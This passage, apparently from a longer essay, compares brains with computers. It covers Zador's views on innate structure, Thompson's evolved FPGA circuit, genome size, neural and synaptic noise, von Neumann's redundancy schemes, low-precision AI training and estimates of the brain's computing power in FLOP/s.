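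Short lifespans may have contributed more to intelligence than any of these. Zador imagines two species that are equally capable as adults. One has 98 per cent of its adult performance at birth, and the other has 50 per cent and needs a month of learning. Other things being equal, the first species wins, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Selection therefore favours brains that start life with a lot of useful structure, which also speeds up later learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador contrasts children with an AI system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, without sleeping, would take nearly four months to ask that many. A machine can practise for as long as its owner pays, so nothing forces its designers to find the structure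 that lets children learn from so little. They may have to look for it deliberately.

Improvements also spread very slowly over generations. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a mutation that increases the number of descendants by 0.1 per cent. The ratio of carriers to everyone else grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation, and it must grow about 10,000-fold before half the population has the mutation. This takes ln 10,000 / ln 1.001, or about 9,200 generations, which at 25 years each is 230,000 years. (Bostrom and colleagues give this figure for a recessive mutation, but a recessive one would take millions of generations, since at first hardly anybody would have the two copies needed to benefit.) An engineer can copy an improvement to every machine overnight. Engineers also have to work with inherited parts, but they can choose to discard them and design a new system from scratch.

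Zador thinks that engineers have less freedom than all this suggests. An aeroplane flies faster than a bird and carries more, but it can't dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently onto a mouse. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specific set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a structure like the brain's will have them all. Language is hard to square with this view. He wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's abilities in language, but they have since become fluent without much new help from neuroscience. His argument may hold up better for physical skills.

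### A circuit that nobody designed

Blind design can also work in electronics. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes the use of a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock or outside components. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

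The algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how much the average output differed between the two pitches. The best string survived unchanged, and the algorithm bred the other 49 members of the next generation mostly from high scorers, with two or three random changes in each. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output, and by generation 650 it responded differently to the two tones. After about 4,100 generations its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

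The final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, and it didn't use them as ordinary logic gates. Digital designers follow rules that ensure each gate settles fully on or fully off before anything depends on it. The algorithm enforced no such rules, so the circuits could exploit any behaviour of the transistors. Some of the necessary cells had no wired path by which they could affect the output. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. He found that disabling one of these cells did severe damage, while disabling some others had little effect. Popular accounts exaggerate this. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), for example, reports that disabling any one of five such cells destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart.

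When Thompson and a colleague later probed the circuit, they found no activity in it while the incoming signal was high. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the signal fell, the circuit responded correctly to how long the signal had been high. They never fully worked out how it did this. Their computer simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy they built from separate chips.

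The circuit also worked less well on other chips of the same model. Without a clock, it could measure time only by the behaviour of its own components, which differs slightly from chip to chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four nominally identical modern chips and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. Moving Thompson's best circuit to another part of its own chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Warming the chip with a light bulb, or opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, shifted the frequencies the circuit could separate. The algorithm had tested every candidate on one patch of one chip, so it had not selected against circuits that depended on that patch.

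Living things avoid the worst of this because each genome has to work in many bodies and conditions. Freethought Blogs' *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007) compares Thompson's circuit to the networks that control an animal's development. Those networks also have odd feedback loops and behave unpredictably when a part is missing, but they have undergone more selection for reliability. Thompson planned to imitate that selection by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages.

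Thompson's experiment suggests that blind design isn't always bad, since he thought a human designer would probably have needed significantly more silicon for the same job. But the search depended on a person to choose a good scoring rule. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because his rule measured only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and so gave no credit for small improvements. The circuit also gives us reason to doubt that a brain could be copied from its wiring diagram, because copies of the circuit had the right connections and still didn't work. It gives us much less reason to doubt that engineers could match a brain's performance, since an engineer who needed to tell the two tones apart could do it easily by adding a clock.

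### Does a small genome mean a simple design?

The inherited instructions for the human brain are too short to list all its connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each holds two bits, and the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about three-quarters of a gigabyte. Zador compares this with the brain's wiring, which he takes to consist of 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Identifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a complete list would take 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's maximum capacity. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its list would take around 58,000 bits and fit easily into its genome.

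The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, one rule is enough to connect every neuron in a grid of any size to its four nearest neighbours.

Zador suggests that this bottleneck may be "a feature rather than a bug". A neural network with too many free parameters can memorise its examples without learning the pattern behind them, and a tight limit on the instructions should favour rules that work in many situations. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing do have similar wiring. Zador adds that the human genome could have been much larger, since one lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences, not extra instructions, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

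Some optimists conclude that the design of human intelligence must be fairly simple. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome's instructions for the brain, with repetition removed, would come to about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not a design for the brain. A brain forms only through a long series of interactions between cells and their surroundings.

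Myers is right that a genome alone doesn't make a brain, but some of what development adds matters less to an engineer than the rest. Much of it is physics and chemistry, such as the way a protein folds. Simulating an embryo would mean reproducing all this, which would be very hard. But the same laws also produce livers and cabbages, so they contain nothing special about intelligence, and an engineer working with other parts can mostly ignore them. The egg cell also supplies the machinery that reads the genome, much as a computer runs a program.

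Experience is a more serious omission from Kurzweil's estimate. People get their language, arithmetic and most of what they know from other people, and a child who grew up alone in an empty room would not reach human-level intelligence. Engineers have to supply this information too, with text, pictures and practice. The genome therefore gives a rough limit only on how much information specific to brains has to be there at the start, not on how much a finished mind contains.

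Even a short design can be very hard to find. There are about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible genomes of human length, and hardly any of them would build a brain. Zador's own examples of simple rules include finding the network that plays Go as well as possible, which is easy to state but takes an enormous amount of computation to do.

The most encouraging calculation for engineers is of how much selection could have added to the human genome since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that selection can add only a few bits per generation. The separation was some 6 million years, or about 240,000 generations, ago. At three bits per generation, selection could have added 720,000 bits, or 90 kilobytes, including all the changes to hips, hands and skin. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains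 lack. A small change can still be improbable, so this doesn't rule out a lucky final step. But if the estimate is right, an engineer who already had the equivalent of an ape's brain would be looking for a change that takes up no more space than 15,000 words of English.

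## Noise in neurons and in electronic circuits

Premise 4 is that electronic hardware avoids many of biology's limits, and noise seems to be one of the easiest to avoid. Noise is random variation in a signal or component that carries no information about the input. A neuron that receives the same input twice will spike at slightly different times, whereas a calculator that gets 7 × 8 right once will get it right every time. This exactness may not be a pure gain, since it requires energy and AI chip designers have lately been accepting less of it.

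### Where a neuron's noise comes from

A neuron's electrical signals are currents of charged atoms flowing through ion channels, tiny protein gates in the cell's outer membrane. Each channel is either open or closed. The voltage across the membrane changes the odds, but as *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains, the random jostling of molecules by heat is what tips an individual channel from one state to the other. In a large patch of membrane the openings average out. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the rule for *N* channels that are each open with probability *p*. The random variation in the current, as a fraction of its average, is:

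√((1 − *p*)/(*Np*))

If each of *N* channels is open half the time, the current through them varies by a fraction 1/√*N* of its average. This is about 1 per cent for 10,000 channels and about 10 per cent for 100.

Small neurons are therefore noisy. The giant axon of the squid, in which physiologists worked out how spikes travel, can be a millimetre thick and seems to behave predictably. Most of the local wiring in the mammalian cortex is only about 0.3 micrometres thick. At that width and below, a single channel that opens by chance can shift the voltage enough to set off a spike when the neuron has received no input. These false spikes become exponentially more common as the fibre gets thinner, and below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres they make it useless for communication. The thinnest axons in any species are about that thick. Thinner ones would use less energy and leave room for more connections,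 but Castelvecchi writes in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that axons already seem to be nearly as thin as they can be. A metal wire contains no channels that could set off a false signal, and the narrowest wires on current chips are less than a quarter as wide as the thinnest axons.

Synapses are noisier still. In *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022) measured how often single synapses release transmitter in response to a spike. They made neurons in slices of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, produce a protein that glows when it meets the transmitter glutamate. Then they triggered one spike at a time and watched individual synapses through a microscope. With calcium close to its level in a living brain, a spike released transmitter only 26 per cent of the time on average. Four times as much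 calcium raised this to 87 per cent. At a level in between, some synapses released transmitter 17 per cent of the time and others 99 per cent. Neighbouring synapses on the same axon failed independently of each other, which suggests that the spike arrived but the synapse failed to respond.

Another review, *Biophysical properties of presynaptic short-term plasticity in hippocampal neurons*, gives a range of 20 to 70 per cent for hippocampal neurons. Even successful releases vary in their effect, because the packets of transmitter differ in size and open at different places on the synapse.

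Researchers do not agree on how much each source contributes. In a detailed computer model of the cortex, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* found that synaptic noise overshadowed the noise from ion channels. But *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* attributes about half of the loss of timing precision in its noisy condition to ion channels. It also cites recordings in which cells in the retina responded quite reliably and cells in the visual cortex, two stages later, responded much less reliably, perhaps because each synapse on the way had added noise. Some of the variation may not be noise, because a neuron can respond differently to the same picture when the rest of the brain is doing something different.

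### Averaging and its price

The brain reduces noise mainly by averaging. Suppose 100 synapses carry the same message to a neuron and each releases transmitter 26 per cent of the time. On average 26 will release, with a typical variation of about 4.4 either way, or 17 per cent of the average. With 400 synapses, the average is 104 and the typical variation is 8.8, or 8 per cent. The signal grows in proportion to the number of synapses, but the noise grows only as the square root of that number, because independent errors partly cancel. Halving the relative noise therefore takes four times as many synapses, or four times as many neurons if the noise is in the neurons.

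A neuron has enough synapses for some of them to carry the same message. According to *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025), modelling suggests that a single neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex receives 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses, compared with about 10,000 in rodents. But most of these must carry different messages, or the neuron would have little information to work with.

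Averaging also cannot remove errors that neurons share. If the noise in every pair of neurons in a group has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the group's average never falls below about 32 per cent (√0.1) of a single neuron's noise, even with a billion neurons.

An animal can also devote more resources to making its synapses reliable. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) studied one kind of connection in the cortex and found about 6 transmitter release sites per contact in humans, compared with 1.6 in rats. If each site had a one in five chance of releasing transmitter, a contact with two sites would release some 36 per cent of the time, and a contact with six would do so 74 per cent of the time. Eichler and colleagues also describe the connections between neurons in the upper layers of the human cortex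 as substantially reliable. The difference from rats is not uniform, since *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that release zones in a deeper layer are similar in size in both species. The release probability of 26 per cent was measured in some rat synapses in a dish, so it cannot be assumed to hold for all synapses.

Digital machines can increase precision far more efficiently than neurons can. Each extra binary digit halves the rounding error in a number, so ten more digits reduce it about a thousandfold. Averaging would require about a million times as many neurons to achieve the same reduction.

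### How digital circuits keep noise out

Transistors are noisy too, since heat jostles electrons as well as proteins. Digital circuits stay exact because every gate removes small amounts of noise from its input. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 0.8 volts for 1, and noise pushes a 0 up to 0.1 volts, the next gate still treats it as a 0 and doesn't pass the noise on. Without this step, noise accumulates. In a chain of 100 amplifiers that each add a little independent noise to the signal, the total is ten times what one amplifier adds.

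Spikes are partly like this. The axon regenerates each spike along the way, so the spike doesn't shrink with distance. But its timing drifts, because nothing corrects a late spike.

A digital gate still fails if the noise is large enough to push a 0 past the threshold, and raising the voltage makes this less likely. If the gap between a clean signal and the threshold is 6 times the typical size of the noise, and the noise follows a bell curve, a gate will fail about once in a billion operations. A chip with a billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, would then make a billion errors a second. Widening the gap to 10 times the noise reduces this to about one error every day and a half. Switching energy rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so if the gap grows in proportion to the voltage, the wider gap requires nearly three times as much energy. An engineer who could tolerate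 frequent small errors could save most of that energy.

### Three machines and a vote

In 1952 von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that can't be made reliable enough. His lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, start with the idea of running three identical machines on the same input and accepting the answer that at least two give.

Suppose each machine is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a particular pair is wrong and the third is right is *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three pairs. The chance that all three are wrong is *p*³. The vote therefore goes wrong with probability:

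3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 0.01, this probability is 0.000298. Tripling the parts and energy and adding a voter therefore makes errors about 34 times rarer. This redundancy doesn't correct a design fault, because all three machines share it and will give the same wrong answer.

The voter is also made of unreliable parts. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the error becomes:

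ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

With ε and *p* both at 0.01, the probability of error after the vote is about 0.0103, slightly worse than a single machine with no vote. Voting is worthwhile only when the voter is much more reliable than the machines, or when the machines have been accumulating errors over many steps. Von Neumann found that repeated voting can hold the error steady in a long calculation only if ε is below one sixth. Above that, the output drifts towards randomness. Applying the method rigorously throughout a network required even more reliable parts, which failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with every additional step, so a calculation 160 steps long would take about 10⁷⁶ of them.

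Von Neumann's better scheme, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After every operation on bundles, another stage pushes the proportion back towards one extreme, much as a gate restores a voltage. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds and failing once in 200 operations. To run eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. He called this impractical for the technology of his day but not necessarily unreasonable for a nervous system, which has many tiny parts. He roughly estimated that a brain would need bundles of about 28,000 to go 10,000 years between serious errors.

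Von Neumann doubted that brains work this way. Nerve fibres seem to convey quantities by how often they spike, which is an analogue method, and the brain appears to get from input to output in far fewer steps than a computer does, which gives errors less chance to build up. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. A synapse that works 26 per cent of the time is far outside his limits, although a neuron that adds up signals from thousands of synapses can be much more reliable than any one of them.

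The general lesson still holds in later theory. Gács (1986) writes that reliable computation with unreliable components must use massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. In ordinary electronics, this maintenance takes little extra hardware. Many memory chips store 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to find and correct any single flipped bit.

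### Copies that can pool what they learn

Because a digital machine restores every signal, a program behaves identically on every chip of the right type. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called such computation "immortal", because the knowledge in the program or the weights survives any particular device. A mortal computation depends on the peculiarities of one device, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that "it dies with the hardware". Human brains are mortal in this sense. A list of all your synapse strengths would be useless to anyone else, because their neurons connect differently. Thompson's evolved circuit was partly mortal, since it worked less well on other chips of the same model.

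Immortality makes learning faster. Engineers can load the same weights into a thousand machines, give each a different batch of text, and average the changes that each machine's batch calls for. Every machine then has the benefit of all thousand batches. People who have read different books can only talk to each other. Speech carries roughly 40 bits per second, and one set of changes to a network with a billion weights, at 16 bits each, comes to 16 billion bits. Reading it aloud at that rate would take more than twelve years. (People don't need to pass on anything so detailed, of course, and a good explanation can save a pupil years of practice.)

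Hinton still thought mortal computation could be worthwhile. Forcing billions of transistors to behave identically takes energy, and a machine that learned to use the quirks of its own hardware might need far less. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes a trade-off in which engineers would give up copying a program to millions of machines but might save a substantial amount of energy. The usual method of calculating gradients needs an accurate model of the hardware being trained, which a mortal machine doesn't have, so Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm instead. It trains a network one layer at a time, without sending errors backwards. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) adapts it to units that are either on or off, partly at random, but nobody has trained a large language model with either version.

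Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) go further in *The hardware is the software*, an opinion paper by physicists. They argue that making any material do what doesn't come naturally to it reduces performance, including electronics made to imitate neurons. On their view, an engineer should ask what biology would have done with transistors. This counts against both copying the brain's noise and assuming that noise is always bad.

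### Could the noise be useful?

If noise serves a function in the brain, a machine without noise might be missing something. There are several candidates for that function.

One use of noise is stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a detector with a fixed threshold pick up a weak signal. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 10, and the signal alternates between 7 and 9. Without noise it never fires. With noise of typical size 1, it fires 16 per cent of the time when the signal is at 9 and about 0.1 per cent of the time when it is at 7, so its spikes follow the signal. With noise of size 10, the figures are 46 and 38 per cent, and the spikes barely follow the signal. Biologists have seen this effect in living animals. Paddlefish, which find plankton by sensing electric fields, detect it from further away when experimenters add a moderate amount of electrical noise to the water,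 and small random vibrations can improve people's balance. But noise helps the neuron in this example because its threshold is too high for the signal, and an engineer who knew about the signal would lower the threshold to 8 instead.

Noise has a more important role in neural sampling theories, which propose that the brain uses it to represent uncertainty. Suppose the shape ahead of you in the fog is probably a dog but may be a bush. Your brain could represent this by switching randomly between the two interpretations and spending 70 per cent of the time on "dog". Other parts of the brain could then estimate the odds from the share of time spent on each. Without noise, according to these theories, the brain would get stuck on one interpretation. The theories remain unconfirmed, and some of the variability they explain has other explanations.

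*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) tested whether unreliable synapses save energy. The researchers trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, using the average strength of the synapses as a measure of energy. In one network, each synapse released at random, with a probability that rose if the synapse mattered to the task and fell if it didn't. This network extracted more information per unit of energy than one with perfectly reliable synapses. A third network had the same average release rate but a fixed probability at every synapse, and it needed more energy than the reliable one. The saving therefore came from learning which synapses should be reliable, rather than from randomness itself. When the researchers also made the most reliable synapses slower to change,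 the network forgot less of its old tasks as it learned new ones.

Real brains also seem to adjust this trade between energy and precision. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* suggests that a well-fed brain uses energy on precision that it can partly do without when food is scarce.

Machine learning routinely uses randomness. Besides starting from random weights, training programs take their examples in random order. A technique called dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Image generators start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a picture, and chatbots usually choose each word partly by chance. All of this runs on exact hardware, which produces the randomness by arithmetic. Turing noted in 1950 that a machine could get much the same effect as a random element by using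 the digits of pi. A digital machine can also turn its noise off, limit it to one layer, or repeat the same "random" numbers later to track down a bug, none of which a brain can do at will.

This reply seems right to me about capability, because any useful noise can be added to a digital machine. But the machine needs extra operations to generate random numbers, while a neuron produces randomness without them.

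There is also reason to doubt that removing noise would make anyone much cleverer. Some neuroscientists argue that in complex tasks, most of the variation in people's behaviour comes from the simplified methods their brains use, and relatively little from noise. A doctor who gives too much weight to one symptom would still do so with noiseless neurons.

### Faults in large machines

Digital hardware also fails, and failures are frequent in large training runs. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 AI chips. During one 54-day period the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78 per cent of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers save the weights at intervals so that after a crash they can replace the faulty part and resume from the last saved copy.

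Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer and keeps running, is harder to notice than a crash. Meta's engineers described a case in 2021 in which files kept going missing from a database. They traced the problem to one processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used calculations like this to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them. Google wrote in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models that it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

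Digital errors are rare, but they can be any size. If a neuron with 10,000 similar inputs loses one, the total changes by 0.01 per cent. In the standard 32-bit format for numbers, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If a training program averages that number with results from thousands of working chips, the error will ruin the combined result. But exactness also makes such faults much easier to find. Google's engineers reran suspect calculations and looked for differences, which works only because a working chip gives the same answer every time.

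### Giving up precision to save energy

AI engineers have deliberately made their arithmetic less precise. Multiplying two binary numbers of *n* digits takes about *n*² one-digit products, so going from 16 digits to 4 cuts this part of the work about sixteenfold. Shorter numbers also take less energy to move around the chip. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision because each unit adds up many inputs, and the rounding errors partly cancel for the same reason that synaptic noise does.

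The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 8-bit numbers, which can take at most 256 values. In test runs, the error that training tries to reduce stayed within 0.25 per cent of its value under 16-bit training. In 2025 Nvidia used 4-bit numbers, which can take at most 16 values, to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The model scored 62.58 per cent on a difficult multiple-choice test, against 62.62 for a version trained in 8 bits. The arithmetic was not all 4-bit, since small groups of numbers shared a scaling factor and a few sensitive layers kept higher precision. Nvidia announced that December that it was using the format to train the two larger models in its Nemotron 3 family.

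The 4-bit method depends partly on added noise. Suppose a thousand gradient values are all 0.1 and the nearest numbers the format can represent are 0 and 1. Ordinary rounding turns every one of them into 0, so the network learns nothing from them. Nvidia's program instead rounds at random, up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.9. About a hundred of the values become 1, which keeps the total close to the correct value of 100.

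In one common design for analogue chips, each weight is the conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the circuit does the multiplying and adding that a neural network needs. But the conductances vary and drift, and no logic gate restores the result to an exact value. In 2025 a team led by IBM researchers retrained small language models for such chips by adding noise to their weights. Under simulated analogue noise, these models performed about as well as ordinary ones with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals. The design still requires converting signals back to digital form between layers, which takes up some of the saving.

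Probabilistic chips make use of noise. The American company Extropic designs circuits from ordinary transistors in which the random motion of electrons flips an output between 0 and 1. A voltage controls the odds of each output, much as it controls the odds that an ion channel is open. In October 2025 the company's researchers estimated that a full machine could generate simple images as well as a conventional AI chip does, with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate comes from a model of the whole system, and generating small images is much easier than generating language. If it holds for harder tasks, engineers will be able to use low-energy randomness where they want it and exact arithmetic everywhere else, possibly on the same chip.

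## Energy, speed and computing power in brains and chips

Premise 4 is that electronic hardware escapes many of biology's limits. To test it, we need quantities that mean the same thing for brains and chips. The number of parts is almost useless for this. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, but a neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor only a handful.

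### A brain, a chip and a data centre

Most of the figures for the brain come from three writers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith drew on conversations with more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Sandberg asked in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) whether the brain's energy use is a reason to doubt that AI is feasible. Jacob Cannell argues in his essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the best that physics allows. Most of the figures for the chip come from Nvidia. The last column multiplies the chip figures by a million and leaves out cooling and networking.

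| | Human brain | Source for the brain | One B200 chip | A million B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic parts | about 10¹¹ neurons | Carlsmith | 2 × 10¹¹ transistors | 2 × 10¹⁷ transistors |
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | Carlsmith | a few per transistor | a few per transistor, plus a network between chips |
| Signalling rate | 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron, on average | Carlsmith | about 2 billion clock ticks a second | the same |
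| Conduction speed | up to 100 metres a second | Cannell | up to about half the speed of light | the same |
| Power | 20 watts | Sandberg | 1,000 watts | 1 billion watts |
| Memory | 60 to 600 terabytes | Carlsmith for the synapses, Cannell for 5 bits in each | 0.19 terabytes | 190,000 terabytes |
| Size and its limits | about a litre; skull and cooling | Cannell | two flat pieces of silicon, each near the largest that chip-making machines can print | several buildings; power, cooling and money |

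Power and conduction speed can be compared directly. The chip uses 50 times as much power as the brain, and signals travel more than a million times faster in wires than in the fastest nerve fibres. Memory is roughly comparable if a synapse's strength holds about 5 bits and the brain stores little anywhere else. On those assumptions, matching one brain's memory would take some 300 to 3,000 chips. The first two rows of the table are not comparable at all. The signalling rates are not really comparable either, because a clock tick moves the chip forward by one small step, while a spike results from adding up thousands of inputs.

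Cannell points out that speed is related to size in much the same way in brains and electronic machines. A neuron can spike at most about 1,000 times a second, and in a thousandth of a second the fastest fibres carry a signal 10 centimetres, most of the way across a brain. In a billionth of a second, a signal in a wire covers about 15 centimetres. An electronic machine the size of a brain could therefore go through the brain's steps about a million times as fast. But if each step took as much energy as it does now, a brain that runs on 10 watts would need 10 million watts, and nobody could cool something the size of a melon that gave off so much heat. Cannell concludes that the brain is slow because this saves energy. An engineer can spread the machine out to cool it, but signals then take longer to travel between its parts.

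### Counting spikes at synapses

The table has no row for computing power because nobody can measure the brain's. Engineers usually state a computer's in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it performs each second. Neurons don't do this kind of arithmetic, so FLOP/s can't directly measure the brain's computing power. Carlsmith instead asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

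His main method is to count the times a spike arrives at a synapse and allow some arithmetic for each arrival. About 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike, the estimate is:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

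Neurons fire far less often on average than the 100 times a second that several earlier estimates assumed, although some can fire faster than that. Each spike uses energy, and Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. Direct recordings may overstate the average, because experimenters tend to find the active cells and miss the quiet ones. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

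The minimum is one operation per arrival, because a program can represent the spike's effect by adding the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher allowance is for details that this addition leaves out. After a spike, the channels at a synapse open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modeling this process takes 40 operations. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to allow for anything he may have missed, such as complicated uses of the synapse's randomness.

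The program must also work out when each neuron fires. Doing this every millisecond for 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁴ updates a second. Sandberg gives the number of operations per update for two standard models. Eugene Izhikevich's simple model needs 13, for a total of 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model needs about 1,200, for a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These totals are close to the upper half of the range estimated from synapses, although both calculations treat each neuron as a single compartment.

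Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent. A B200 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a single chip is already fast enough, though it falls far short on memory.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates run from about 10¹² operations a second to more than 10²⁹, mostly because researchers disagree about what a simulation must include. The method above does no arithmetic at a synapse until a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, as some simulations do, would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update can take several operations. In 2002, Paul Thagard counted the brain's proteins as processors and estimated 10²¹ calculations a second. Henry Markram, who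 led a large brain-simulation project, has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith argues that what happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model can therefore leave out most of the molecules if it responds to incoming signals with the same outgoing signals as the cell. This is a good reason to think that nobody needs to model every protein, but it doesn't show how simple the model can be, because the rule that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones might be very complicated.

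The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence before adding anything, while others started from all the known biology and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Better experiments might not settle this quickly. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in 2017, they found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information, even though they could observe and alter every part of it.

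Averaging the published figures would be a mistake, because they aren't independent measurements. Many come from multiplying a number of synapses by a spike rate, and if that approach is wrong, all of those figures are wrong. It is better to decide which details probably affect behaviour and use the estimate that includes them.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided the question of detail by starting with the retina, whose job engineers could already do. The retina detects edges and movement in an image and sends the results to the brain along about a million fibres. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec estimated that a computer could do the same work with about 10⁹ calculations a second. A whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that it would need about 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

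This estimate depends on how well the program replaces the retina, and on whether the rest of the brain computes as much for its size as the retina does. For both reasons, Carlsmith gives the estimate less weight than the one based on counting synaptic events. Some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons need much more computing than Moravec allowed, though Carlsmith regards them as weak evidence. In 2019, K. Eric Drexler made a similar comparison using systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably match the brain.

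AI Impacts compared communication instead of arithmetic. It estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second and looked up how many FLOP/s accompany that much traffic in real computers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These approaches might all share a mistake, but their results are within a few orders of magnitude of the spike count, which is some evidence that they are roughly right.

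### What 20 watts allows

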